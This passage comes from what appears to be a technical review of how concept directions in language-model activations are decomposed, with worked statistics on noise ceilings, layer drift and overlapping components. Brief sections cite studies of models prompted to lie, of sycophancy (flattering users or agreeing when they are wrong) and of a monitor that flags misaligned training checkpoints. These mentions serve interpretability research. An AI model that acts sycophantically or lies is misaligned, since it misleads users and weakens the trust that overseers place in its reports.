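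Son and colleagues subtracted each control from its matching refusal to get one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the models. They then defined a "common direction" halfway between the two. Each refusal direction had a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the common direction, and a remainder of length 0.32 to 0.39. Son and colleagues concluded that most of each direction is shared.

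These projections add nothing to the cosines. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of $\rho$, the line halfway between them makes half the angle with each, so

$$\text{projection} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}, \qquad \text{remainder} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

| Cosine between the two directions | Projection | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
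| 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The last two rows reproduce the published ranges. Perpendicular directions would still have a projection of 0.71 onto the common direction, because each makes up half of it. In terms of R², the common direction explains 85% to 90% of each refusal direction, but it would explain 50% even if the two were perpendicular. A fairer measure is how much of one refusal direction the other explains, which is 49% to 63%, with a baseline near zero for random directions.

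The average of $n$ perpendicular directions of equal length explains $1/n$ of each. If someone averaged the jealousy direction with those of four unrelated emotions to get a "general emotion" direction, the result would explain 20% of jealousy.

Son and colleagues have better evidence that the two kinds of refusal overlap. Each kind has its own matched controls, so the two directions don't share a reference, and subtracting the controls removes most of the effect of topic and wording. A further check on wording is less convincing. They argue that shared wording can't explain why the two kinds of refusal prompt have similar activations, because the activations for the two kinds of control were even more alike. But if shared wording were the explanation, we would expect the controls to be at least as alike as the refusal prompts.

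They also trained linear classifiers and compared them with classifiers trained on shuffled labels, to measure how well a classifier can do from chance patterns alone. The classifier that separated all refusals from all controls beat its shuffled version by about 0.45 in AUROC, while the one that distinguished the two kinds of refusal beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. This comparison doesn't depend on the halfway direction. However, a classifier trained on both kinds of refusal could do well by using the sum of their directions, even if those directions were perpendicular.

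Testing a classifier on the kind of refusal it was not trained on is more informative than the cosine. Classifiers trained on safety refusals were right about knowledge refusals 80% to 86% of the time. Classifiers trained on knowledge refusals were right about safety refusals only 58% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the two kinds of refusal have something in common, but a classifier for one can't simply replace a classifier for the other. The cosine could not have shown this asymmetry, because the cosine between two vectors is the same whichever comes first.

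### The noise ceiling

Even if the true target is exactly a sum of its components, R² will fall short of 100% because researchers estimate the target from a limited number of texts. The highest value R² could reach is called the noise ceiling.

Splitting the texts gives an estimate of it. Compute the target direction separately from two random halves of the texts, and let $r$ be the cosine between the two results. Each result is the true direction, with squared length $S$, plus noise, with squared length $N$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise is nearly perpendicular to everything else, so

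$$r = \frac{S}{S + N}.$$

If $r = 0.70$, then $N = 0.43\,S$. Averaging the two halves cuts the squared length of the noise in half, to $0.21\,S$, so the squared cosine between the full estimate and the true direction is $1/1.21 \approx 0.82$. In general,

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{2r}{1+r},$$

which psychologists know as the Spearman–Brown formula. With perfect components, R² would be about 0.82. A measured R² of 0.70 would then be 85% of what is attainable.

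Noise in the components lowers the ceiling further. If the only component were a direction for the same concept, computed from a separate set of texts of the same size, its cosine with the target would be 0.82 and R² would be 0.68.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured how quickly this noise shrinks. With eight stories for each side of a concept pair, two independently computed directions had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. The noise formula predicts this increase. Using 16 times as many stories should divide $N$ by 16, which would raise a cosine of 0.39 to 0.91 and one of 0.47 to 0.93. For two halves of the full set, with 500 stories each, the formula predicts about 0.98, slightly below the measured 0.994.

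The cosine between two independent estimates of a direction is also the ceiling on R² when the target is computed from only one of them. A target based on eight stories per side therefore can't have an R² much above 0.47, even with perfect components. Those eight-story directions still separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, so a direction can classify well without being precise enough to decompose. The Yoruba directions described earlier had a split-half agreement of 0.105, which puts the ceiling for a target computed from both halves at 0.19.

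Random splits only measure noise that differs between the halves. If every text uses the same few prompts or characters, both halves contain the same quirks, and the ceiling comes out too high. Geng and colleagues used five pairs of characters per trait and compared directions from different pairs. The median agreement was 0.595 for the same trait and 0.003 for different traits. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the same-trait figure gives a ceiling of about 0.88 for the average of five directions. Nghiem and colleagues had another model paraphrase all their extraction prompts, and the new directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones. The lowest was 0.65, for power-seeking in a Qwen model. Splitting by character, topic or wording would give a more realistic ceiling than splitting at random.

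### Using the same texts twice

Independent noise lowers R², but noise shared by the target and the components can raise it. For example, if six unrelated concepts each have their own positive texts but use the same negative texts, any quirk in the negative texts affects all six directions.

With eight texts on each side and an agreement of 0.43, noise makes up 57% of each direction's squared length. Half of this noise comes from the negative texts, which all the directions share, so every pair of directions has a cosine of about 0.285. Five of these directions then explain 19% of the sixth's squared length, by the formula for equal cosines. With 128 texts per side, they explain less than 1%. More data solves the problem of shared noise, but it would not remove a systematic difference between neutral and emotional texts.

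Reusing texts whose labels are related is worse. In an invented example, a model's activations have only two coordinates, one for superiority and one for relevance, each equal to 1 or −1. A researcher takes equal numbers of texts with each combination and labels a text as jealous when both coordinates are 1. The jealous texts average (1, 1) and the rest average (−1/3, −1/3), so the jealousy direction, which is the difference between these averages, is (4/3, 4/3). From the same texts, the superiority direction is (2, 0) and the relevance direction is (0, 2). Adding two thirds of each gives the jealousy direction exactly, with an R² of 100%, even though the model represents only superiority and relevance.

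Collecting new texts for the target would remove the shared noise but might not change this result. Stories about jealousy usually contain a successful rival and a field that matters to the narrator, so the jealousy direction would still include both of these. To avoid this, the comparison stories would need the same rival and stakes, but a narrator who is happy for the winner.

### Which controls to run

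The most useful control replaces the components with unrelated concepts. A researcher who fits jealousy to three components could extract directions for a hundred other concepts, using the same method, kind of reference and number of texts. Refitting jealousy to 1,000 random sets of three from this pool would show how often unrelated concepts fit as well as the original three. Some of the concepts should be as unpleasant as jealousy, unlike the weekday placebo. The texts needn't cost much, since Scherbakov and colleagues paid about $0.48 per concept pair for 1,000 stories on each side.

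Unrelated concepts can be a stricter baseline than random vectors. Nghiem and colleagues trained a monitor to detect when a model had become misaligned, using their seven trait measurements, and tested it on training runs with new datasets. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved versions of the model), compared with 36.9% when it used seven unrelated concepts, such as formality and humour, and 43.9% when it used random directions.

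The control has to repeat every choice the researcher made after seeing the data. If the published fit uses the best layer out of 32, the control should also use the best layer for each random set. The same applies to choosing the best three components from a longer list. Components from a learned dictionary need their own baselines because there are so many to choose from.

Shuffling the right labels tests the rest of the procedure. For the 171 emotions, shuffling the emotion names across stories and repeating every step would still give an R² of 100% for each emotion from the other 170, which would reveal the problem. Shuffling the wrong labels can make the test uninformative, as in a permutation test in the appendix to Son and colleagues' paper. That test involves randomly swapping the knowledge and safety labels within each set of four prompts and recomputing the cosine between the two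 refusal directions. But if the real directions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping half the labels would turn both into roughly (½, ½), with a cosine near 1. Because swapping makes the directions more alike, the test can't show that a cosine of 0.75 is unusually high.

Swapping the refusal with its own control in a random half of the pairs would work better. This reverses the sign of those differences, so the real directions cancel and only noise is left. Any alignment that remains on average must come from the texts or the procedure.

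The simplest safeguard against shared noise is to compute the target and the components from separate data, including separate reference texts. Researchers who have already used the same texts for both can split them in half, compute the target from one half and the components from the other, and compare this fit with one where both come from the same half. The drop in R² when the halves differ shows how much sharing texts inflates it.

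A reader can place an R² between a null baseline and a noise ceiling. Suppose five components explain 60% of a target, unrelated components with the same reference explain 42%, and the noise ceiling is 82%. The fit is then 18 of a possible 40 points above the baseline, a little under halfway to the ceiling.

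## How should changes across layers be read?

Repeating the fit at every layer gives a curve of R² against depth, and another curve for each weight. A curve that rises and then levels off may mean that the model assembles the concept over those layers, but more ordinary processes can produce the same curve. Shou and Guan interpret their classification accuracy as a sign of assembly, calling its climb to nearly 100% "representation maturation". *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) likewise looks for concept formation in the layers around the point where a concept's texts separate best.

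### Content carried forward

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so most of a concept direction at one layer is still there at the next. For differences in means, Scherbakov and colleagues write this as an exact sum:

$$v_{\ell} = \Delta e + \sum_{b<\ell} (a_b + m_b)$$

Here $\Delta e$ is the difference between the two sets of texts before the first layer, and $a_b$ and $m_b$ are the differences in what attention and the feed-forward network add in layer $b$. If the newest addition is half as long as the direction so far and perpendicular to it, the old and new directions have a cosine of 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89. Whole activations can overlap even more. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found cosines above 0.95 between those of adjacent late layers.

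If no layer after the tenth adds anything to the target or the components, R² stays at its layer-10 value through the last layer. An R² of 60% at twenty layers therefore does not count as twenty replications.

In a vector fit, R² can rise only if later layers add something, but what they add may have nothing to do with the component concepts. Suppose a target and two components are perpendicular and have length 1 at layer 10. Later layers then add the same vector to all three, perpendicular to each of them, such as one that makes the answer "High" more likely. R² is 7% when this vector has length 0.5, 33% at length 1, and 71% at length 2. It rises only because the three directions now share the added vector, though the curve could be mistaken for the model building the target concept from the components.

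In a score fit, R² can rise across layers even if the angles between the directions stay fixed, because the texts may vary more along a shared axis in later layers.

### One map for every direction

Suppose that the step to the next layer acts on every concept direction through the same linear map $L$. If $t = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + r$, then

$$Lt = w_1 Lc_1 + w_2 Lc_2 + Lr.$$

If the sum was exact, $r$ is zero, so the sum stays exact with the same weights. Dividing the new directions by their lengths would rescale the weights. If $L$ only rotates the space, all lengths and angles stay the same, so imperfect fits also keep their weights and R².

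A map between layers that stretches some axes more than others can change R². For example, R² is 50% for a target of (1, 1) and a component of (1, 0). Tripling the first coordinate of both gives a target of (3, 1), a component of (3, 0) and an R² of 90%. The same map applies to every concept, so this rise isn't evidence that the model has done anything specific to the target.

Real layers are nonlinear, but Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part*, found that a single map works fairly well for mathematical concepts. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each of 201 concepts, such as rings and metric spaces. Gangloff ran the texts through four other models, averaged the last-token activations for each concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. For comparison, Gangloff built 20 pseudo-concepts, each from 90 texts drawn at random from the whole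 collection.

A concept's directions at adjacent layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, and so did those of the pseudo-concepts. This gradual drift is therefore a property of the residual stream, and a direction can persist from layer to layer without representing any concept.

Gangloff then fitted a rotation between two layers using 75% of the concepts and tested it on the rest. The table gives the cosine between the predicted and actual directions, as a range over the four models:

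| Distance between layers | Assuming no change | Using the fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.87–0.96 | 0.94–0.98 |
| 4 layers | 0.58–0.79 | 0.79–0.91 |

The rotation did better in every model, so much of the drift is common to all the concepts. The similarities between concepts also kept nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. Least squares uses only the cosines between directions, so if these cosines also kept their size, a decomposition would give nearly the same weights and R² at each layer.

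*Steering Awareness* (2025) found a similar result with vectors for everyday concepts such as anger. It fitted one linear map plus a constant to 140 concept vectors and used it to predict changes at a later layer for other concepts. The predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual changes, compared with 0.44 for a model that could only rescale each vector.

### Noise moves forward too

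Most studies use the same texts at every layer, so chance patterns in those texts affect the directions at all of them. If several texts about rings happen to mention clocks, the ring direction will have a clock component throughout the model.

Gangloff's figures suggest that sampling noise matters when comparing layers. The split-half reliability of a concept direction was about 0.70 in the middle layers, so directions from different texts at the same layer seem to agree less than directions from the same texts at adjacent layers. The pseudo-concepts, which contain only this noise, persist across layers as well as real concepts do.

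A bump in R² that lasts ten layers could therefore come from a single chance error in sampling. Computing the whole curve separately on each half of the texts would help show whether it does. Gangloff points out that shared noise can also make the rotation's fit and the correlations between layers look stronger than they are.

### How far directions rotate

The drift adds up across layers. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, the mean cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a band of layers where it forms was 0.285, and the cosine was below 0.5 for 91.5% of concept-model pairs. Estimation noise probably can't explain most of this. In seven of the models, directions estimated from separate halves of the texts had a mean cosine of 0.970, although that check used the layer where the texts separate best and noise should be low.

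This conflicts less with Gangloff's results than it seems to. If the cosine shrank by a factor of 0.89 at every layer, it would fall to 0.28 after 11 layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* divides a model's full depth into an average of 2.21 bands per concept, so the bands in a 28-layer model would average about 13 layers. General drift could therefore produce a rotation of this size even if no concept were forming. Because the study didn't include pseudo-concepts, its results can't distinguish general drift from concept formation. Its mean also depends on where the bands begin and end, since directions can rotate further over longer bands.

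*Geometric Evolution Maps* also tested whether a direction works better for removing a concept once it has settled. Removing the direction just after each band reduced the final separation between texts more than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases. But the layer after the band is also deeper, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the concept. When compared with other layers of similar depth, the settled layers gave a larger reduction in only 263 of 493 cases, about as often as expected by chance. An earlier control had favored the settled layers in 94.5% of cases, mainly because it compared removal at several layers with removal at one shallower layer.

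Shou and Guan attribute their early directions' poor performance at later layers to surface cues, but rotation could also explain it. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared steering directions across layers in four models. For nearly all their extraction methods, the cosine between a direction and its counterpart was about 0.5 two layers later and near chance eight layers later. An early jealousy direction might therefore fail at later layers even if it had captured jealousy well.

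Relations between directions within a layer were steadier. At every depth tested, directions that changed how much risk the models took were nearly perpendicular to directions that changed how the models described themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compute cosines within each layer and then average them. Averaging the vectors across layers before computing cosines changed their results about eightfold. A decomposition should likewise be fitted separately at each layer before any averaging.

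### When the relation itself changes

Some changes are too large for a shared map to explain. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) computed the direction from false to true statements under prompts for honest answers and under prompts for lies. The two directions started roughly parallel, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended nearly opposite.

No linear map can turn two exactly parallel directions into opposite ones, because if $t = 2c$, then $Lt = 2Lc$. To do so with nearly parallel directions, it would have to greatly amplify the small difference between them. It is much more likely that the model processed the two kinds of prompt differently. Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence by copying the average outputs of a few attention heads from the lying runs into the honest runs. This moved the answers and the rotation towards those of the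 lying runs. Copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

The R² curve alone would be misleading about this change. If the lying direction were the target and the honest direction the only component, R² would start near 1, fall to 0 and return to nearly 1, as if the original relation had recovered. But the weight would go from about +1 to about −1, so the R² and weight curves need to be read together.

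### Wording in the early layers

A good fit in the first layers may come from vocabulary. When Gangloff averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, the directions separated each concept's texts from the others with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on the input embeddings, before any layer had run. Simple word statistics reached 0.98. Texts about related concepts share words, so the concepts' directions could already overlap in the embeddings.

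Using only the last token hides the effect of vocabulary at first, because that token's embedding contains nothing about the earlier words. The AUROC was about 0.50 at the embedding, rose to between 0.65 and 0.67 after one layer, and levelled off between 0.72 and 0.79. Part of this rise could be attention collecting words from earlier in the text rather than a concept forming. Among texts that word statistics scored about equally, the later layers still separated concepts with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64, so they do seem to add something beyond vocabulary, though much less than one would infer from the full curve.

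A simple check is to compute the same decomposition from word statistics and draw its R² as a horizontal line on the plot.

### Choosing the best layer

Reporting only the layer with the highest R² tends to overstate the fit. Suppose the true R² is 50% at all 32 layers and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest estimate would average about 60%. If the errors were so correlated that the 32 estimates behaved like three independent ones, it would average about 54%.

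Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the bias that comes from choosing a layer by its test score instead of on separate validation data. For classifiers on networks trained on brain recordings, this raised the reported peak by an average of 0.034 and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, it reversed the comparison between the chosen layer and the output layer. They also plotted an untrained copy of each network. In one case, the untrained copy reproduced an early peak that might otherwise have looked like something the network had learned.

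The bias can also be very small. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose directions on one held-out set and tested them on another, with thousands of examples. The layer it used was within 0.006 AUROC of the best one for every model and concept. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) estimated a bias of at most 0.010. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), a layer chosen with 100 examples performed within 0.3 percentage points of the best layer in a full search. None of these figures is for the R² of a decomposition, which may be noisier.

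Even when the bias is small, the position of the peak may mean little. Gangloff identified the layer with the best separation in each of 30 random halves of the texts. In one 64-layer model, it was layer 24 for ten of the halves and layer 60 for the other twenty. A researcher with only one of those halves could have concluded that the concepts peak early or late, depending on the sample.

### A sounder procedure

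The null baseline and the noise ceiling belong on the same plot as R² at every layer, because both can change with depth. Suppose R² rises from 30% at layer 10 to 60% at layer 30, while the baseline rises from 15% to 42% and the ceiling from 60% to 90%. R² has doubled, but it has only moved from 33% to 38% of the way between the baseline and the ceiling.

A baseline can come close to the real result, as Gangloff's own decomposition shows. Gangloff fitted the directions for 14 mathematical structures as combinations of the directions for the ingredients in their definitions (a monoid, for example, is a semigroup with an identity element). At the middle layers, R² was about 0.2, compared with 0.12 to 0.17 for the same number of random concepts. A structure's own ingredients fitted it better than another structure's ingredients in only about 60% of cases.

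A study that needs a single layer should choose it on data separate from the evaluation set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* chose its detection layer by cross-validation on the training texts, so the choice could not bias the evaluation.

It also helps to test whether the weights from one layer work at another. With weights $w_a$ from layer $a$, and the target $t_b$ and components $C_b$ from layer $b$,

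$$R^2_{a \to b} = 1 - \frac{\lVert t_b - C_b w_a \rVert^2}{\lVert t_b \rVert^2}.$$

In an invented example with perpendicular components, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.4 at layer 10, with an R² of 80%, and 0.3 and 0.9 at layer 20, with an R² of 90%. The R² values are similar, but the layer-10 weights explain only 40% of the layer-20 target. If they had explained nearly 90%, the layer-20 fit would have added little evidence, since the model could produce that result just by carrying the directions forward from layer 10.

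Researchers should use separate texts for the two layers, because shared noise will otherwise make the weights transfer better. Unstable weights can also cause poor transfer, so researchers should first check that weights fitted on one half of the texts work on the other half at the same layer. For jealousy, this test would help show whether the growing weight on relevance reflects a real change in the relation or the earlier weights would have fitted the later layers about as well.

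## What do the individual weights mean when the components overlap?

When two components point in similar directions, very different sets of weights can give almost the same fitted sum. R² can then be reliable even though the weights are not. In an invented example, components A and B have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. The two rows differ only in the target's cosine with B:

| Target's cosine with A | Target's cosine with B | Weight on A | Weight on B | R² |
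|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.16 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.49 |

The target seems to contain the opposite of B when their cosine is 0.60, but a little of B when it is 0.65. Changing the wording of the prompts could easily cause a difference this small. If B changed as much as Nghiem and colleagues' directions did on average when they paraphrased their prompts, and the new part of B was perpendicular to the target, the cosine would fall from 0.60 to 0.53.

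B's weight is positive if B's cosine with the target is higher than its overlap with A alone would produce, and negative if it is lower. A has a cosine of 0.70 with the target and 0.9 with B, so that overlap would give B a cosine of 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 with the target. B's actual cosine is 0.60, so its weight is negative, but a cosine of 0.65 would make it positive. Least squares divides the difference from 0.63 by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 to get B's weight, which is therefore about five times the difference.

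The sum of the two weights changes much less than the individual weights do. It rises from 0.68 to 0.71, while the difference between them falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Shifting weight from B to A adds a multiple of A − B to the fitted combination. This changes the combination only a little, because A and B are so similar that A − B is short. Using the weights 0.61 and 0.11 for the target that has a cosine of 0.60 with B would only lower R² from 0.49 to 0.48.

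*The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in real data. One regression uses 81 features of a material's composition to predict the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. With 810 materials, the weights varied between samples by about their average size or more. With 16,200 materials, they were much steadier, and R² was about 0.74 on both training and test data. But the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass still had weights of opposite sign, although they measure nearly the same thing and correlate with the temperature in the same direction.

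More data can therefore make the weights more precise without making them easy to interpret. A negative weight on B correctly describes what B adds once A is in the sum, but it doesn't mean that B and the target are opposites.

### Variance inflation

The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much overlap magnifies the errors in a weight. To compute it for component $i$, fit that component as a weighted sum of the other components and call the explained variance $R_i^2$. Then

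$$\text{VIF}_i = \frac{1}{1 - R_i^2}.$$

In a score fit with given component scores, Sharma and colleagues show that the variance of a weight is

$$\text{Var}(w_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} \times \text{VIF}_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of texts and $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the target's score among texts with the same component scores. Collecting more texts shrinks $\sigma^2/N$ but leaves the VIF as it is. In a vector fit, the VIFs are the diagonal entries of the inverse Gram matrix.

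In the example, B explains 81% of A, so the VIF is 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3. Errors in the weights are √5.3 ≈ 2.3 times as large as they would be with perpendicular components. *Persuasion Index* (2026) follows a convention that a VIF above 5 deserves attention and one above 10 is a problem. With two components, these thresholds correspond to cosines of 0.89 and 0.95 between them.

With three or more components, the pairwise cosines may not reveal the problem. Suppose A and B are perpendicular and C lies halfway between them. No cosine is higher than 0.71, but C is a weighted sum of A and B, so its VIF is infinite. The 171 emotion vectors have the same problem because they add up to zero. If someone used all of them as components for another concept, adding the same number to every weight would leave the fitted sum unchanged, so the weights would not be unique.

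### Sycophancy and personality traits

A cosine compares the target with one component and ignores the rest, whereas a weight in a joint fit depends on all the components. This difference matters for the proposal in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) to write the sycophancy direction as a weighted sum of directions for personality traits. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The traits are the six in psychology's HEXACO model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness.

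They made 200 contrasting pairs of prompts for each trait and 200 for sycophancy. They computed differences in means at middle layers of four small models (Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 1.5B). They reported only the cosine between sycophancy and each trait, and left the weighted sum for a "full paper version".

Sycophancy was closest to extraversion. It had little or no overlap with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality, but a notable overlap with honesty-humility. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, part of that trait, amplifies sycophancy. Their explanation implies a positive cosine, which is surprising because people who flatter others to get what they want score low on honesty-humility.

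Overlap between the traits could also explain the positive cosine between sycophancy and honesty-humility. Suppose sycophancy has a cosine of 0.5 with extraversion and 0.3 with honesty-humility, and the two traits have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. A joint fit then gives extraversion a weight of 0.57 and honesty-humility a weight of −0.10, so the positive cosine for honesty-humility would come entirely from its overlap with extraversion.

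A trait can also improve the fit when its cosine with the target is near zero. Suppose conscientiousness has a cosine of 0 with sycophancy and 0.5 with extraversion, and extraversion again has a cosine of 0.5 with sycophancy. Adding conscientiousness to the fit gives it a weight of −0.33 and raises R² from 0.25 to 0.33. Subtracting conscientiousness helps because this removes a part of extraversion that sycophancy lacks.

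Some formulas can be checked without a joint fit. For example, Jain and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be roughly agreeableness minus conscientiousness. If this were exact, sycophancy's cosines with the two traits would be equal in size and opposite in sign. For its cosine with conscientiousness to be as close to zero as −0.1, the two traits would need a cosine of 0.98 with each other. The formula therefore fits the reported results badly unless the two trait directions are almost identical.

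The joint fit would need only the six cosines already plotted and the 15 cosines between pairs of traits. It would show how much of the sycophancy direction the six traits explain together, and the variance inflation factors (VIFs) would show which weights are reliable.

The same researchers' next paper on sycophancy, *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), describes three kinds of sycophancy, each as a combination of narrower traits. Strategic ingratiation, for example, combines flexibility and liveliness with low sincerity. The researchers turned each combination into a persona prompt, ran Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations with each persona, and subtracted the activations for a neutral persona in the same situations. They didn't test the combinations as weighted sums of trait directions.

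The three sycophancy directions overlap a lot, with cosines of 0.63, 0.75 and 0.87 at layer 18. Using them together as components would give variance inflation factors of 2.3 to 5.7. Jain and colleagues attribute the overlap to a common sycophancy direction, but subtracting the same neutral persona from all three would also raise the cosines. Linear classifiers still separated the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards, so a high cosine doesn't make two directions interchangeable.

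Pairwise cosines still help predict the side effects of steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for "nervous" and "careless" have a correlation of 0.601. Steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, though the effect was smaller.

### Orthogonalising in sequence

One way to deal with overlap is to replace the components with perpendicular axes, as in the earlier worked example, so that each axis has its own share of R². The Gram–Schmidt method does this in sequence, keeping only the part of each component that is perpendicular to those before it. The order therefore determines which component gets the part they share. For the target with cosines of 0.70 and 0.60, the split is:

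| Order | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.490 | 0.005 |
| B first | 0.135 | 0.360 |
| Average of both orders | 0.312 | 0.182 |

A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the components. This treats the components alike, but splitting the shared part evenly is also a convention.

Gram–Schmidt can badly distort later vectors. *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) applied it to embeddings of twelve policy narratives and found that the resulting vectors could no longer be interpreted as representing the narratives. The paper favours orthogonalising the vectors together, which removes the dependence on order but still distorts them when the overlap is large. Two directions with a cosine of 0.9 are only 26 degrees apart, so making them perpendicular means turning each by 32 degrees,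 or one by 64.

### Removing all the other components

Shou and Guan's purification also requires no ordering of the components, because it subtracts from each one its projection onto all the others. But the weights on purified components are easy to misread.

Let $p_i$ be component $c_i$ after purification and rescaling to length 1. It is perpendicular to all the other original components, and its dot product with $c_i$ is $\sqrt{1 - R_i^2}$, or $1/\sqrt{\text{VIF}_i}$. Write the fitted sum as $u_1 p_1 + \dots + u_k p_k$ and take its dot product with $c_i$. Every term except the one with $p_i$ vanishes. In a vector fit, the fitted sum also has the same dot product with $c_i$ as the target does, so

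$$\frac{u_i}{\sqrt{\text{VIF}_i}} = c_i \cdot t, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad u_i = \sqrt{\text{VIF}_i}\,(c_i \cdot t).$$

The weight on a purified component is therefore the original component's cosine with the target, multiplied by the square root of its VIF. In the example, the cosines of 0.70 and 0.60 become weights of 1.61 and 1.38. B gets a large weight even though adding it to A raises R² by only 0.005. This can happen because the purified components have a cosine of −0.9 with each other, so the two terms mostly cancel.

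A component's unique contribution is the amount by which R² rises when it joins the others. This equals the squared dot product between the target and the purified component:

$$\text{unique}_i = (p_i \cdot t)^2 = \frac{w_i^2}{\text{VIF}_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on the original component. For B, that is 0.158²/5.26 ≈ 0.005. Purification does isolate the unique part, but to measure it, researchers have to compare each purified component with the target separately instead of fitting them jointly.

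The same derivation holds for a score fit before the scores are standardised, except that the dot product with the fitted sum replaces the cosine with the target. Shou and Guan's weights for superiority and relevance can therefore still include what the two directions share.

### Ridge and its price

Ridge regression keeps the original components and makes the weights more stable. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.58 and 0.08 when the target's cosine with B is 0.60, and 0.46 and 0.21 when it is 0.65. The weights change about half as much between the two cases as they do without the penalty, and R² falls by less than 0.02 in both. Sharma and colleagues show that a version of the VIF for ridge can't exceed 1/(4λ), so a penalty of 0.025 keeps it at 10 or below however much the components overlap.

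However, the weights now depend on the penalty. When the target's cosine with B is 0.60, B's weight is −0.16 without a penalty, 0.08 with λ = 0.1 and 0.18 with λ = 1. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the cosines with the target, so a very strong penalty makes the joint fit equivalent to comparing the target with each component separately. Sharma and colleagues note that changing the penalty can change the weights drastically while hardly changing the predictions, and that no particular penalty is right for interpretation.

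### Reporting what is shared

Another option is to report the shared part without assigning it to any component. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) does this for two kinds of representation that predict the same brain activity. It finds the unique part of each by comparing the full model with a model that omits that representation, then subtracts both unique parts from the total to get the shared part. As a second method, it removes one representation from both the brain activity and the other representation, then fits what remains.

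In the example with A and B, R² is 0.495, of which 0.135 is unique to A, 0.005 is unique to B and 0.355 is shared. Most of what the fit explains therefore can't be attributed to either component alone, which the weights don't show.

The shared part can also be negative, which happens when two components explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone. In the example with extraversion and conscientiousness, the unique parts are 0.33 and 0.08. They add up to 0.41, which is more than the R² of 0.33, so the shared part is −0.08. A full breakdown quickly becomes unwieldy with more components. For the six HEXACO traits, it would have 63 parts, one for each combination of traits.

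### ICON decomposition

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, use a rule that gives the shared part to the strongest concept. They want to know whether medical image classifiers rely on shortcuts, such as a patient's sex instead of signs of disease. Their method divides the variance of a layer's activations among labels for the concepts and for the outcome the network should predict. The data points are images and the whole activation is the target, so this is not a vector fit, but correlated concepts raise the same problem. The method has four steps:

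1. Use partial least squares to find a weighted mix of labels and a direction in activation space whose values have the highest covariance across the images.
2. Subtract what this pair accounts for from the labels and the activations, and repeat until a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. For each direction, rank the labels by their squared weights in the mix. Add them to a regression in that order, and credit each label with the extra variance it explains.
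4. Add up each label's credit over all the directions, and report the variance that no label explains as a separate share.

The third step works like Gram–Schmidt, except that the data determine the order.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON and seven other methods on 90 small networks trained on artificial images. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images and 60 others merely correlated with one of those 15. Each method received 30 concepts and 500 images. They measured error on a scale from 0 (exact recovery of each concept's importance) to 1 (complete disagreement). In the two hidden layers they examined, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best other method at each layer.

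Two of those methods, standardised coefficients and last-entered sums of squares, are common ways of handling overlap. Standardised coefficients are the weights from an ordinary regression on rescaled variables, while last-entered sums of squares credit each concept only with its unique contribution. Neither method gave irrelevant concepts more credit as their correlation with relevant ones increased, whereas crediting each concept with its own separate R² inflated their importance 8- to 16-fold. But even when irrelevant concepts correlated with nothing, standardised coefficients and last-entered sums of squares gave them 3 to 7 times as much credit as ICON did.

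Much of ICON's advantage over last-entered sums of squares seems to come from needing less data. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while the last-entered method needed about 5,000 to match it in the final hidden layer. At the network's single output, where ordinary regression is easier, the last-entered method had a slightly lower error (0.14 against 0.15).

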